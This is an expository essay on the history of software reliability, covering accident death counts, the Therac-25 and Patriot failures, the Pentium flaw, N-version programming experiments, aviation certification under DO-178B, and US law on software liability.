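Hoare's main evidence that the danger had been exaggerated was a count of deaths by MacKenzie, the historian of the proof dispute. Hoare wrote that of several thousand deaths linked to computers, errors in software explained only ten or so. The published figures are different. MacKenzie (1996), in *Knowing Machines*, reprinted the count, which first appeared in 1994 and covers accidents worldwide up to the end of 1992. It comes to about 1,100 deaths:

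| Main cause | Deaths |
|---|---|
| Interaction between people and computers | 988, plus "tens" of cancer patients |
| Physical faults, mostly radio interference | 48 |
| Software error | 30 |
| Too little information to tell | 9 |

MacKenzie gave the total as 1,100 plus or minus 1,000. Stricter definitions could bring it down to about 100, while unreported cases could roughly double it. Most cases came from a newsletter that relied on the English-language press, which seldom covers single deaths in factories. Software errors may also be underreported because they leave no broken part for investigators to find. Three airliner disasters, each with more than 250 deaths, account for three quarters of the total, so reclassifying one of them could change the results substantially. In most of the human-computer interaction cases, the computer did what its designers intended and a person misread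 it or gave it the wrong instruction.

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, caused two of the 30 deaths from software error by overdosing patients. The other 28 were American soldiers whom an Iraqi Scud missile killed at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, in February 1991. The Patriot defence system there counted time in tenths of a second and converted the count to seconds with a rounding error of 0.0001 per cent. Programmers had improved the conversion but missed one place that needed the change, so the program compared times that no longer matched. The mismatch grew while the system stayed on. After more than 100 hours it was about a third of a second, so the radar searched for the Scud in the wrong part of the sky.

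Engineers already knew about the fault and had sent out a correction, which arrived a day late. A restart took 60 to 90 seconds and would have reset the clock, but army officials had assumed that nobody would run the system for so long without one. The fault was harmless under the operational profile they imagined, but it was almost certain to cause trouble at Dhahran because the system ran for longer there.

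The total is small compared with the 4,274 people who died on British roads in 1992 alone. MacKenzie found this puzzling, because software rarely works when people first use it. The computer scientist David Benson had asked online for an example of a real-time system that worked adequately the first time people other than its developers used it in earnest. He received one suggestion, and people disputed it.

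MacKenzie argued that the warnings had helped to prevent the disasters they described. Designers believed that computers were dangerous, so they kept them away from the most critical controls and added mechanical interlocks, backup systems and other barriers. MacKenzie thought this explanation was almost certainly right, but it is hard to test without a comparison group of designers who trusted computers. If he was right, the low death toll is partly a result of designers' distrust, which makes it weaker evidence that the programs were good. The toll could also rise if people came to believe that software was safe.

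Surfing Complexity's *How did software get so reliable without proof?*, a blog post on Hoare's paper, adds system operators to his explanation. Hoare mentioned operators only as a source of error, but they also notice problems and keep systems running when software fails.

### Selling software with known bugs

IBM sent fixes to its mainframe customers, who decided whether to install them. In the 1990s the internet made it cheap to send a fix, or a new version, to millions of people. Netscape put a trial version of its web browser online in October 1994 for anyone to download, and Microsoft built an update service into Windows 98. Because suppliers could repair a product after selling it, they had less reason to delay its release.

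A beta test is a trial of a nearly finished program by people outside the company. Adams's figures help explain its appeal. If 10,000 people use a program for a month, they accumulate about 830 years of use. A fault that occurs once in 50 years of use will appear about 17 times, while one that occurs once in 5,000 years will probably stay hidden. The supplier learns about most of the faults that matter without paying the testers.

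In *Why We're All Beta Testers Now* (2014), the technology columnist David Pogue recalls telling a class at Columbia Business School never to treat customers as beta testers. Students who had worked at software companies replied that every product ships with known bugs. They said a company fixes the big ones, releases the product to bring in revenue and polishes it later. Pogue accepts free trials labelled as such, but he objects to companies selling unfinished software without telling the buyers.

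In the mid-1990s, the software professionals Edward Yourdon and James Bach defended early release on principle, arguing for "good enough" software. Bach considered a product good enough when it had sufficient benefits and no critical problems, its benefits sufficiently outweighed its other problems, and improving it further at that moment would do more harm than good. Delay counted as a harm because customers went without the product in the meantime. Richard Hill had taken much the same view in the proof dispute.

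The argument's weakness is that the supplier weighs delay against failures, and it knows what a delay will cost it but sees only part of the harm that failures do to its customers. Shortly before his death in 2002, Dijkstra complained that people had been served so poorly that they expected their computers to crash all the time. If he was right, their patience was little evidence that the products were good enough for them.

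### The Pentium flaw

Buyers sometimes refused to accept that a fault was too rare to matter. In 1994 Thomas Nicely, a mathematician at Lynchburg College in Virginia, found that Intel's new Pentium processor gave wrong answers to certain divisions. Dividing 4,195,835 by 3,145,727 gives about 1.33382, but the Pentium gave 1.33374. The chip used a built-in table to divide, and five entries that should have held values were empty. The fault was in hardware, but it was a design mistake, like a software bug, and every copy of the chip had it.

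Intel had already found the flaw and was correcting it in new chips without announcing it. When Nicely's discovery became public, Intel replied that the error would occur in about one in 9 billion random divisions. A typical spreadsheet user, doing around 1,000 divisions a day, would encounter it once in 27,000 years, which is rarer than anything in Adams's table. Intel offered replacements only to customers who could show that their work required them.

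IBM, which sold Pentium computers but also made a competing processor, did its own calculation. It assumed that a spreadsheet user might do more than 4 million divisions a day, on numbers more likely than random ones to trigger the flaw, and concluded that the error could occur every 24 days. IBM stopped shipping its Pentium computers on 12 December. Eight days later Intel offered a free replacement to any owner who wanted one, and it set aside $475 million for the cost.

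The two estimates differ by a factor of about 400,000, almost entirely because they make different assumptions about how the chip was used. Buyers could not easily tell which assumptions fitted their own use. The chip also gave no sign of an error, so a person who got a wrong answer might never find out, and no patch could change the table inside the chip. Relatively few owners asked for a replacement. Many had apparently objected less to the risk than to Intel deciding for them that it did not matter.

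### Attackers and the cost of bugs

The argument that rare faults are tolerable also holds only if nobody is looking for them. An attacker who finds one unusual input that lets them into a program can use it as often as they like, so a fault that would trouble an ordinary user once in 5,000 years can cause a million failures in a day. Hoare acknowledged in 2009 that no reasonable testing could remove such vulnerabilities, and that attacks rather than fatal accidents had finally interested the software industry in proof. Regehr (2012), a computer scientist responding to Hoare's paper, wrote that security had become a major weakness of software since 1996. He thought suppliers were stuck releasing software and then patching it, and he knew of no better way out than fully proving security properties.

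In 2002 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, published an estimate of what inadequate software testing cost the American economy. The researchers surveyed software developers and users in financial services and in car and aircraft manufacturing. They asked developers about the extra work of finding and fixing errors late, and users about the cost of failures and repairs. They then estimated how much both groups would save if developers found errors closer to the stage at which they introduced them. The savings came to about $1.8 billion a year in manufacturing and $3.3 billion in financial services. The researchers used employee numbers to extend these figures to the rest of the economy and arrived at a total of $59.5 billion a year, about 0.6 per cent of the national product.

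The researchers extrapolated more than nine tenths of that total from two industries that depend heavily on software. They estimated that feasible improvements in testing would save only $22.2 billion of it, leaving most of the cost in place. How the cost was divided matters more for the "good enough" argument. Users bore more than half, and the disclaimers in their contracts usually prevented them from recovering it from suppliers. A supplier could therefore judge correctly that further testing would cost it more than it saved, even when the total savings, including those to users, would have exceeded the cost.

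### What testing and repair relied on

Field repair depended most on tracing failures to their faults and fixing those faults permanently. A few faults caused half of the failures, and they would keep causing trouble however long people used the program unless engineers found and removed them. Failures were easier to trace when engineers could repeat them. Regression tests also depended on repeatability, because a test that once exposed a fault is useful only if it exposes the fault again when someone reintroduces it.

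Restarts and data audits worked without anyone tracing a failure to its cause or reproducing it, and a restart works best when the failure does not repeat. Constant patching changed the program after testers had first approved it. Programmers therefore tested each new version before release, so the program had to stay the same only between updates. Adams's figures also hold only if people keep using the program much as they did when the frequent faults were found, a condition outside the four properties.

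## How aviation and medicine handled software that must not fail, 1985 to 2011

Most software suppliers ignore a fault that causes a failure once in 5,000 years of use, but that rate would be far too high for an airliner. Littlewood and Strigini write that civil aircraft are usually required to have less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. The maker of the Therac-25, the radiotherapy machine that overdosed patients in the 1980s, claimed even smaller probabilities for some computer errors, without evidence.

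### The Therac-25 overdoses

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) built the Therac-25 to treat cancer with a beam of electrons or, for deeper tumours, with X-rays. Hospitals in the United States and Canada had eleven of them. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machines gave six patients massive overdoses. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the accidents from lawsuits and government records.

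An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks that stopped the beam if the machine was not set up safely. AECL left many of these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead. One programmer had written that software over several years, reusing routines from older models.

On 21 March 1986 an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons, and quickly corrected it. X-ray treatment uses a much stronger beam, with a metal target in its path. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and the program detected corrections only during the first part of that time. If the operator finished her correction within the eight seconds, a race condition like the one in the cash machines meant that one part of the program positioned the equipment for electrons while another kept the beam settings for X-rays.

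The screen showed "Malfunction 54" and a dose far below the prescribed one, so the operator pressed a key to continue. The patient had been prescribed 180 rads, but later simulations suggested that he received between 16,500 and 25,000. He died five months later. AECL's engineers could not reproduce the malfunction and reportedly told the hospital that an overdose was impossible. The hospital started using the machine again on 7 April. Four days later the same thing happened to another patient, who died within three weeks. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, then had the operator repeat what she had typed, and they found that the overdose occurred only when she typed fast. AECL's engineer could not reproduce it until Hager explained this.

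An overdose in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987 had a different cause. During set-up, the program added 1 to a counter on every pass through a routine and checked the position of the equipment only if the counter was not zero. The counter could not exceed 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the program skipped the check. The operator gave the "set" command at that moment. The patient may have received 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86, and died in April of complications related to the overdose. He already had terminal cancer, which may be why MacKenzie counted only two deaths from the machine.

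The Therac-20 contained the same fault that killed the Tyler patients. At the University of Chicago, where students trained on one, the physicist Frank Borger had noticed that fuses blew whenever a new class arrived. He found that the students were triggering the fault by editing the settings in unusual ways. The machine's protective circuits kept the beam off, so nobody was hurt.

### The maker's confidence and the regulators' response

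In a 1983 safety analysis of the Therac-25, AECL assumed that testing had reduced programming errors, and it left any remaining ones out of the calculation. It put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, without explaining why. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, AECL blamed a faulty switch, although its engineers could find nothing wrong with it. It modified the machines and announced that they were at least 100,000 times safer. When a patient at Yakima developed burns that December, the hospital's physicist found it hard to believe that the machine was at fault because of that figure. AECL told the hospital that the Therac-25 could not have caused the injury and that there had apparently been no similar cases, though it knew about Hamilton.

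The FDA had not tested the Therac-25 before it went on sale. AECL only had to show that the machine was substantially equivalent to a product already on the market. After the second Tyler accident, AECL advised hospitals to remove the cap from the up-arrow key and tape over the switch. The FDA objected that the letter did not describe the danger, declared the machine defective and demanded a plan to correct it. AECL revised the plan repeatedly over the next year. After the second Yakima accident, American and Canadian regulators told AECL to advise hospitals to stop using the machine for routine treatment.

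The final plan corrected the known faults and added hardware protection, including interlocks and a circuit that shut off the beam after a single excessive pulse, whatever the software did. Edward Miller of the FDA wrote in 1987 that the agency could not be certain it had found every dangerous software fault, but was confident that the new safety features would prevent a catastrophe. The FDA later improved its reporting system and extended its guidelines to software. However, Leveson's thirty-year retrospective, *The Therac-25* (2017), noted that software often controlled the hardware backups still in use, so they were not independent of it.

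### Why testing cannot show very low failure rates

AECL's quality assurance manager told hospitals that the Therac-25's software had been tested for 2,700 hours, then explained that this meant 2,700 hours of use. Even 2,700 hours of use without a problem would have been weak evidence of safety.

Butler and Finelli point out in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that software does not wear out, and that it either meets its specification or does not. A deterministic program can still have a failure probability, because its inputs vary unpredictably and the ones that make it fail arrive at unpredictable times. The Zune, for example, had a 1 in 1,461 chance of freezing on a day picked at random from a four-year cycle.

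Suppose a program fails at a constant average rate of λ failures an hour, and testers run it for n hours under realistic conditions. The probability that they see no failures is e^(−λn). If they do see none, they can rule out any rate so high that a clean test would have had less than a 5 per cent chance. The highest rate they cannot rule out, known as the 95 per cent upper limit, is the one that makes the chance exactly 5 per cent:

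e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20) / n ≈ 3 / n

After 2,700 hours without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3/2,700, or about one failure in 900 hours. To lower it to one in a billion hours, testers would need 3 billion hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years. They could run several copies at once, but Butler and Finelli thought projects could rarely afford more than ten, which would still take 34,000 years.

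Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar result by asking how confident an observer should be after a test with no failures. Someone who starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for 1,000 hours without failing should give it an even chance of lasting another 1,000. To give it an even chance of lasting another billion hours, that person would first have to see it run for a billion hours without failing. Starting with a high opinion of the program reduces the testing needed, but then most of the confidence comes from that opinion.

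Fixing bugs during the test does not help enough. Butler and Finelli studied six programs whose failure rates had fallen as programmers removed bugs, and assumed the rates would keep falling in the same pattern. At that pace, it would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to find just the last bug that had to be removed before each program was reliable enough. Faster computers have since made much longer simulated tests possible. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, welcomed this, but warned that such tests are only as good as the simulator and the program that checks the answers.

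Aviation could not drop the requirement as excessive. Even if a system fails catastrophically only once in a billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years has about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many such systems.

### Writing the same program 27 times

Engineers protect against broken hardware by installing spare parts that are unlikely to break at the same time. A second copy of a program does not protect against a programming fault, because both copies contain it. In the 1970s researchers proposed having separate teams write different programs from the same specification, a method called N-version programming. The programs run side by side and the system uses the majority result, so a mistake in one of three does no harm if the other two are right.

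If the versions fail independently, voting makes the system far more reliable. Suppose each of three versions fails once in a million runs. The chance that a particular pair fails on the same run is one in a trillion, and there are three pairs, so the vote goes wrong about three times in a trillion runs. Testers could calculate this rate by measuring each version separately and multiplying, instead of testing the complete system for thousands of years.

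In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently. They asked 27 students at two American universities to each write, working separately, a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 test cases to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared their answers with those of another program that had already been through several million tests.

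Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was wrong in less than 1 per cent of cases. But two or more failed together in 1,255 cases, when their individual failure rates would have produced only about 126 such cases if the failures had been independent. In two cases eight programs failed at once. Some students had made the same mistakes. Four compared angles by comparing their cosines, which works in exact mathematics but not always with a computer's rounded numbers. More than one forgot that three points on a straight line can form an angle of 180 degrees as well as zero.

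Versions can fail together even when their authors make unrelated mistakes, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1 per cent of inputs are hard, and each program gets a tenth of those wrong and everything else right. Each program then fails on one input in 1,000. If these failures were independent, two programs would fail together on one input in a million. Instead, they both fail on one in 100 of the hard inputs, which is one in 10,000 of all inputs.

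The sharpest critics were Algirdas Avižienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming and later lead author of the taxonomy of faults and failures, and his former students. They objected that the programs were small, that 200 acceptance tests were too few and that nobody had required the students to follow a proper development method. In their own six-version experiment, programmers removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair of those faults was identical. Avižienis conjectured that a rigorous process would have eliminated most of the faults that Knight and Leveson found.

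In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their own programs had failed less often than those in any of the critics' experiments that reported failure rates. The six-version experiment had not tested whether its programs failed independently, and counting identical faults was no substitute, because different faults can cause failures on the same input. The experiment's 64-page specification also told programmers which algorithms to use, which left them less room to differ. A later NASA study with 20 programs, in which one of the critics took part, confirmed that failures were not independent.

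The reply is convincing on independence, but nobody had shown how much a stricter process would reduce joint failures. Littlewood and Strigini concluded from several experiments that multiple versions do improve reliability, though much less than independence would imply. Knight and Leveson did not say that the method was useless. The improvement for a particular system is hard to measure, because joint failures in a very reliable system are too rare to observe in a practical test. The method was also expensive. According to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), programmers have begun experimenting with it again now that language models can write extra versions cheaply.

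### What certifiers accepted instead

Aviation authorities kept the one-in-a-billion target for aircraft systems but did not ask for a measured failure rate for software. They instead accepted process evidence, meaning evidence about how developers had written, reviewed and tested the software. The main standard was DO-178B, which the American aviation standards body RTCA published in 1992. Its 2011 successor, DO-178C, added guidance on newer techniques, including formal verification.

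Both standards set five levels according to the worst effect that a software failure could have on the aircraft. The higher the level, the more checks the developer must complete, and the more of them someone other than the author must carry out. At the top three levels, developers must also show that their tests have exercised the structure of the code:

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | What the tests must cover |
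|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, such as a crash | Every condition, shown to affect the outcome by itself |
| B | Hazardous | Every decision, both ways |
| C | Major | Every statement |
| D | Minor | No structural requirement |
| E | No effect on safety | No requirement |

Suppose a program allows the engines to reverse their thrust only if the left or right wheels are on the ground and the pilot has pulled a lever. At level B, one test in which the program allows it and one in which it refuses would cover this decision. At level A the developer must show that each of the three conditions can change the answer while the others stay the same. That takes four tests out of the eight possible combinations:

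1. Left wheels down, right wheels up, lever pulled: allowed.
2. Both sets of wheels up, lever pulled: refused, so the left wheels matter.
3. Left wheels up, right wheels down, lever pulled: allowed, so the right wheels matter too.
4. Left wheels down, right wheels up, lever not pulled: refused, so the lever matters.

These tests would show whether a programmer had left out one of the conditions, but not whether the specification should have included a fourth, such as the speed of the wheels.

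Certifiers also considered what would happen if the software failed anyway. On the Airbus A310, two different programs controlled the slats and flaps, the movable surfaces that give a wing extra lift at low speed. If the programs disagreed by more than a set amount, the system disconnected itself, and the crew could use backup procedures to fly on and land. This design could tolerate an error in either program, as long as both did not make the same mistake at once. Swedish railways used a similar arrangement, in which a disagreement turned the signals red. The aircraft needed backup procedures because it could not stop in flight the way a train can stop at a signal.

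After an aircraft accident, independent investigators looked for the cause, and authorities could order changes to every aircraft of that type. The hospitals using the Therac-25 at first had no comparable system. The hospital in Yakima had to investigate its first injury without knowing that other hospitals had seen similar ones.

### The argument over process evidence

Littlewood and Strigini wrote that under DO-178B the authorities required a very low failure probability, could not establish it, and so accepted "some other, insufficient method of certification". Nobody had shown that completing the level A checks produces a failure rate of one in a billion hours, though following good practice may well improve software. By 2011 there was still little hard evidence of how much the recommended practices helped, and no one collected figures on how often a property that engineers had "proved"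 turned out to be false.

A company's past success with a method gives only limited assurance about its next program. Suppose a company has used a method on ten programs, and all ten met the requirement. Under Littlewood and Strigini's formula, someone with no earlier opinion should put the chance that the next program will meet it at 11/12, or about 92 per cent. The company would already have needed billions of hours of operation for each of the first ten programs to establish that they had met the requirement. Littlewood and Strigini later suggested that reviews and proofs are better evidence that a program has no faults than of how often a faulty program will fail.

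Some engineers drew the opposite conclusion from the same mathematics, arguing that the authorities were right not to ask for a number nobody could demonstrate. Defenders could also point out that by 2011 airliners had flown with software certified under DO-178B for well over a decade, and investigators had not traced a fatal crash to a coding mistake in it.

That record is good evidence that the whole system worked, but it does not establish a rate of one catastrophic software failure in a billion hours. If a fleet has flown 100 million hours without such a failure, the true rate could still be as high as three in 100 million hours, which is 30 times the target. The record also reflects backups, pilots and investigations, so it cannot be used to isolate the contribution of the coding rules. In October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 twice pitched nose-down over the Indian Ocean, injuring more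 than 100 people, because its flight control software mishandled false readings from a faulty unit. The crew regained control and landed.

The rules protect less well against a bad specification. In 2018 and 2019 two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed and killed 346 people after software repeatedly pushed their noses down in response to false readings from a single sensor. The software did what its designers had specified. Leveson and Turner had found that most computer-related accidents came from mistakes in the requirements, and that the Therac-25 was unusual in involving coding errors.

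A program's reliability record also depends on the conditions in which the program ran. The European rocket Ariane 5 used guidance software that had worked on Ariane 4. Ariane 5 picked up horizontal speed faster, and on its first flight, in June 1996, one value became too large for the 16 binary digits allotted to it. The calculation that failed was not needed after lift-off. The backup computer ran the same software and had failed in the same way a moment earlier. The rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds into the flight. Hoare recalled that managers responded to the crash with more testing, reasonably arguing that a test which ran the faulty code would have exposed the error before launch.

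### What certification relied on

Certification depended most on running the same program the assessors had approved. When AECL changed the Therac-25's software, the FDA told the company to retest it rigorously after every modification and to check that each copy was exact. The bound of 3/n likewise applies only to the version that ran for those n hours, and only if it ran under conditions like those in service.

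To win approval under DO-178B, developers also had to trace each requirement to the code that implemented it. The standard's coverage rules worked only for programs made up of statements and decisions that an engineer could list. Accident investigation was worthwhile because a lasting fix developed after one accident could protect every aircraft of the same type.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that the FAA requires flight-critical software to execute deterministically. Deterministic execution makes tests easier to interpret, but engineers could not always repeat a failure, as AECL's engineers found at Tyler. The Therac-20's protective circuits kept the beam off without anyone having to reproduce, trace or repair the fault, and would have done so even if the software had changed.

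## How the law left the cost of bugs with users, 1979 to 2023

Aviation authorities checked software before anyone flew with it. Most other software reached users without such a check, and the law became involved only when something went wrong and someone sued. This section covers United States law. The European Union has recently taken a different course by treating software as a product.

In the 1970s and 1980s many businesses bought their first computer systems, some of which never worked properly. *Chatlos Systems v. National Cash Register Corp.* (U.S. District Court for the District of NewJersey, 1979) was an early suit over such a system. Lawyers were already calling for reform by then. In *Computer Malpractice and Other Legal Problems*, Weikers (1988) described a growing number of these suits and repeated an old estimate that as many as 40 per cent of all computer systems failed.

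A user who lost money to a bug faced three barriers. A court first had to decide whether software was a good or a service. The economic loss rule then blocked most claims for negligence, and the supplier's standard licence usually blocked the rest.

### Goods or services

Nearly every American state has adopted Article 2 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model sales law that covers goods but not services. Whether software counted as a product or a service also mattered, according to *Software Product Liability* (1990), because the maker of a product can be held strictly liable, while a provider of services generally cannot. Strict liability means paying for harm that a defect caused even if the maker was careful. Courts used various tests to decide how to classify software.

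By the 1990s, courts had largely settled on applying Article 2 of the Uniform Commercial Code to off-the-shelf programs and the general law of contracts to programs written for one customer, according to *Software Liability* (Kaner, 1997). Kaner, a software tester who became a lawyer, explains that Article 2 adds an implied warranty to a sale, a promise that the product is fit for ordinary use and matches the claims on its packaging and in its manual. But Article 2 also lets sellers disclaim that warranty, as long as the disclaimer is conspicuous, and limit the damages they will pay.

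A customer who had paid for custom work could sue over careless service, but not for malpractice, where a court judges the work against a profession's standards. Kaner thought there was no such thing as computer malpractice, because programmers had no generally accepted standards. A federal court had refused to recognise computer malpractice in 1992.

### The economic loss rule

The economic loss rule bars most negligence claims over lost money alone. Musser explains that courts justify the rule differently depending on whether the two sides had a contract.

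When people have no contract with each other, the worry is that liability would have no limit. If a careless programming mistake stopped an airline's check-in system for a day, the airline would lose fares, its passengers would miss meetings, and hotels and taxi drivers at their destinations would lose customers. If all of them could sue the programmer's employer, that mistake might cost the company more than it was worth.

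A buyer and a seller could have agreed in advance who would pay if the product failed. The US Supreme Court relied on this argument in a 1986 case about faulty ship turbines. If buyers could sue for negligence whenever a product disappointed them, they could get around the bargain they had made.

The rule affects software more than most products, though neither justification was designed for software. A faulty ladder can break someone's leg, whereas a faulty accounting program can usually only lose money. Musser therefore considers the rule close to immunity for developers whose software does not control a machine. In one recent case, owners of Intel processors complained that a security patch had slowed their computers by up to half. The court dismissed their negligence claim under the rule.

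The rule varies by state. After hackers stole customer data from the retailer Target, a federal court examined the law of eleven states and found that in six of them the rule did not automatically bar the customers' claims. Suppliers that wanted more certainty used their licences to get it.

### Terms inside the box

Software companies printed their terms on or inside the package, often under plastic wrapping, which gave these "shrinkwrap" licences their name. A typical licence disclaimed all warranties and limited damages to the price of the software. Some added other restrictions; Kaner quotes an antivirus program's licence that forbade customers to publish reviews without the company's consent.

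Courts at first doubted that such terms were binding. Step-Saver, a retailer, ordered software by telephone and received it in boxes with a disclaimer printed on them. In 1991 a federal appeals court held that the sale was complete before the boxes arrived, so the disclaimer was not part of the contract. In 1996 another appeals court enforced a shrinkwrap licence against a man who had bought a program in a shop, because he could have read the terms and returned the program for a refund. A year later the same court applied this reasoning to a computer bought by telephone and wrote that "competent adults are bound by such documents, read or unread".

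The 1996 case did not involve a disclaimer of warranties. Kaner wrote in 1997 that it would be a major departure for a court to enforce a disclaimer that the customer could not have seen before the sale.

### Mortenson v. Timberline

The construction contractor M.A. Mortenson had used Timberline Software's Bid Analysis program since at least 1990. The program compared subcontractors' prices and found the cheapest combination for a project. In July 1993 Mortenson ordered eight copies of a newer version from Timberline's dealer, who signed the purchase order. Timberline had printed its licence on the disk pouches and inside the manuals. The licence limited any damages to the fee the customer had paid.

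That December Mortenson used the program to prepare a bid for work at a Seattle hospital. The message "Abort: Cannot find alternate" appeared 19 times during the day. Mortenson submitted the program's figure anyway, won the contract and then learned that it had bid about $1.95 million less than it intended.

After Mortenson sued, an internal Timberline memo came to light, dated 26 May 1993, nearly seven weeks before the purchase order. It described a bug that caused "two rather obscure problems" if four conditions were met, and concluded that this did not appear to be a major problem. Other customers had apparently encountered the bug, and Timberline had sent some of them a newer version. Timberline's lead programmer later acknowledged that anyone who reproduced the four conditions closely enough could get the same error message as Mortenson.

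No court ever decided whether the bug had caused the low bid, because Timberline asked for judgment on the licence alone. The trial judge agreed, but remarked that the ruling might have been different in 1985. In *MA Mortenson Co. v. Timberline Software Corporation* (2000), the Supreme Court of Washington upheld the decision by seven votes to two. The majority reasoned in three steps:

1. The purchase order was not the whole contract, since it left several matters open, such as how many hours of support Timberline would provide.
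2. A contract can form in layers, with some terms arriving after the order. Mortenson accepted the licence by using the software, whether or not anyone there had read it.
3. The limit on damages was not unconscionable, meaning so harsh or so well hidden that a court should refuse to enforce it. Mortenson was an experienced business, the licence was in capital letters on every pouch, and the whole industry used similar ones.

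Mortenson had argued that the limit was unfair because Timberline had not disclosed the bug. The majority replied that a defect discovered after the sale could not make such a clause unfair, and quoted an earlier decision that described these clauses as allocating "unknown or undeterminable risks". This part of the reasoning is weak because, although Mortenson did not know about the risk, Timberline had described it in writing before the sale.

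Justice Sanders, dissenting with one colleague, thought the majority had rewritten the contract. Mortenson had made an offer in its purchase order, and the dealer had accepted by signing it, which completed the contract. A licence that arrived later was only a proposal to change it. In the cases the majority followed, the seller had made the offer and so could set its terms. Sanders added that a supplier who considers its licence essential can raise it before shipping. The dissenters would have sent the case back to decide whether Mortenson had agreed to the change.

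### The attempt at a uniform law

The majority in Mortenson also cited the Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act (UCITA), a new model law that adopted the same theory of layered contracts. A national body that drafts laws for the states had approved it in July 1999. It had begun as a proposed addition to the Uniform Commercial Code, and Kaner had called an early draft "a disaster in the making". He thought the drafters were interested almost exclusively in letting companies decide by contract who would bear a loss, and hardly at all in using the law to make products better. He partly blamed technical people, because too few of them had offered to help the drafters.

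Only Virginia and Maryland enacted UCITA. Several other states passed laws to protect their residents from it, and its drafters stopped promoting it in 2003. UCITA's failure did little to help users, because courts could reach much the same results under the existing Code, as the Washington court had.

### When software injured people

The economic loss rule does not apply when a defect injures someone. In August 1987 Ford Lewis was driving a pickup he had bought two days earlier, with his seven-year-old grandson beside him. The engine stalled in an intersection, and a logging truck hit the pickup and killed the boy. The family blamed a chip that held the settings for the fuel system. General Motors denied that the chip was defective and said the engine had been running.

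According to the trial judge's findings, quoted in the Supreme Court of Alabama's *General Motors Corp. v. Johnston* (1992), General Motors had known about the stalling and redesigned the chip, but it told only its dealers, who installed the new chip if a customer complained. The jury awarded the boy's mother $15 million in punitive damages, and General Motors appealed.

Paramjit Singh had heart surgery in October 2004 at a hospital in Everett, Washington. During the operation, a monitor made by Edwards Lifesciences malfunctioned, and a catheter heated up and destroyed his heart. A mechanical device kept him alive for 11 weeks until he could have a transplant. In *Singh v. Edwards Lifesciences Corp.* (2009), the Court of Appeals of Washington traced the fault to Layout 6, abandoned software that Edwards had never removed and that could disable the safeguards against overheating.

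Edwards had known of the bug since 1998. In 2002 a catheter caught fire in Japan, moments after doctors took it out of a patient. Edwards still did not warn hospitals, and removed Layout 6 only from monitors that came in for repair. Three of the Everett hospital's 11 monitors had been repaired, and Singh's surgeons used one of the other eight. The jury awarded his family $31.75 million, and Singh a further $8.35 million in punitive damages. According to HeraldNet's *Jury's $40 million award stands in cooked-heart case* (2008), the trial judge said the company "chose to cross their fingers and roll the dice". The appeals court upheld the awards.

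Timberline, General Motors and Edwards had each corrected a known fault for customers who ran into trouble. Adams's figures had supported a similar policy for IBM's customers, who usually did better to install a fix only after they hit the problem. That policy is sensible if the first failure is a nuisance, but not if it can kill someone. Under the licence, Timberline could have owed at most its fee, whereas Edwards had to pay millions of dollars in punitive damages.

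Injured people still had to prove that the software was at fault. A baby died after a monitor's alarm failed to sound, and the parents lost their case in South Carolina in 2012 because their experts' evidence about the monitor's software was inadequate.

Toyota's critics had similar difficulty for years. Drivers reported that their cars accelerated by themselves, and Toyota blamed floor mats and sticking pedals. Toyota had already won three trials when a jury in Oklahoma City considered a 2007 crash that injured Jean Bookout and killed her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. The plaintiffs claimed that the throttle software was badly designed and did not meet industry standards, according to *Toyota Sudden Unintended Acceleration lawsuit ends in landmark verdict*, an account by their law firm, Beasley Allen.

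In October 2013 the jury awarded $3 million and found that Toyota had acted with "reckless disregard" for others. It was the first jury to accept that faulty electronics could make a Toyota accelerate, as the Los Angeles Times' *Jury hits Toyota with $3-million verdict in sudden acceleration death case* (2013) reported. Toyota settled before the jury could add punitive damages. The verdict did not settle whether the electronics were to blame. Federal authorities had tended to agree with Toyota that they were not, according to a column in the same newspaper, *Toyota faces the wrath of a jury* (2013).

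### The case for leaving losses with users

Kaner wanted more liability but fairly described the case against it. A buyer should be free to ask for a product that is cheaper, less reliable and ready sooner, and to promise not to sue. Two businesses negotiating such a deal can decide for themselves who carries the risk and who insures against it. Nobody knows how to write software without defects, so a law that demanded perfection would bankrupt the industry.

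Beard, Ford and colleagues argue in *Tort Liability for Software Developers* (2009) that it may be efficient to make a manufacturer pay for every accident caused by the software in its brakes, because drivers have no control over it. But people choose, install and maintain the programs on their own computers, and if the developer had to pay for every loss, users would have less reason to keep their antivirus software up to date. Mortenson's 19 error messages also suggest that users can sometimes prevent a loss. Beard and colleagues warn against discouraging innovation too, and cite an estimate that information technology produced about two thirds of the acceleration in American labour productivity in the late 1990s.

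Volunteers write free software that anyone may copy, and many companies build products on it. This makes liability difficult in another way, since a volunteer who earned nothing from a program could hardly pay for all its users' losses. Musser cites a survey of 123 articles on software liability, none of which favoured holding such developers liable.

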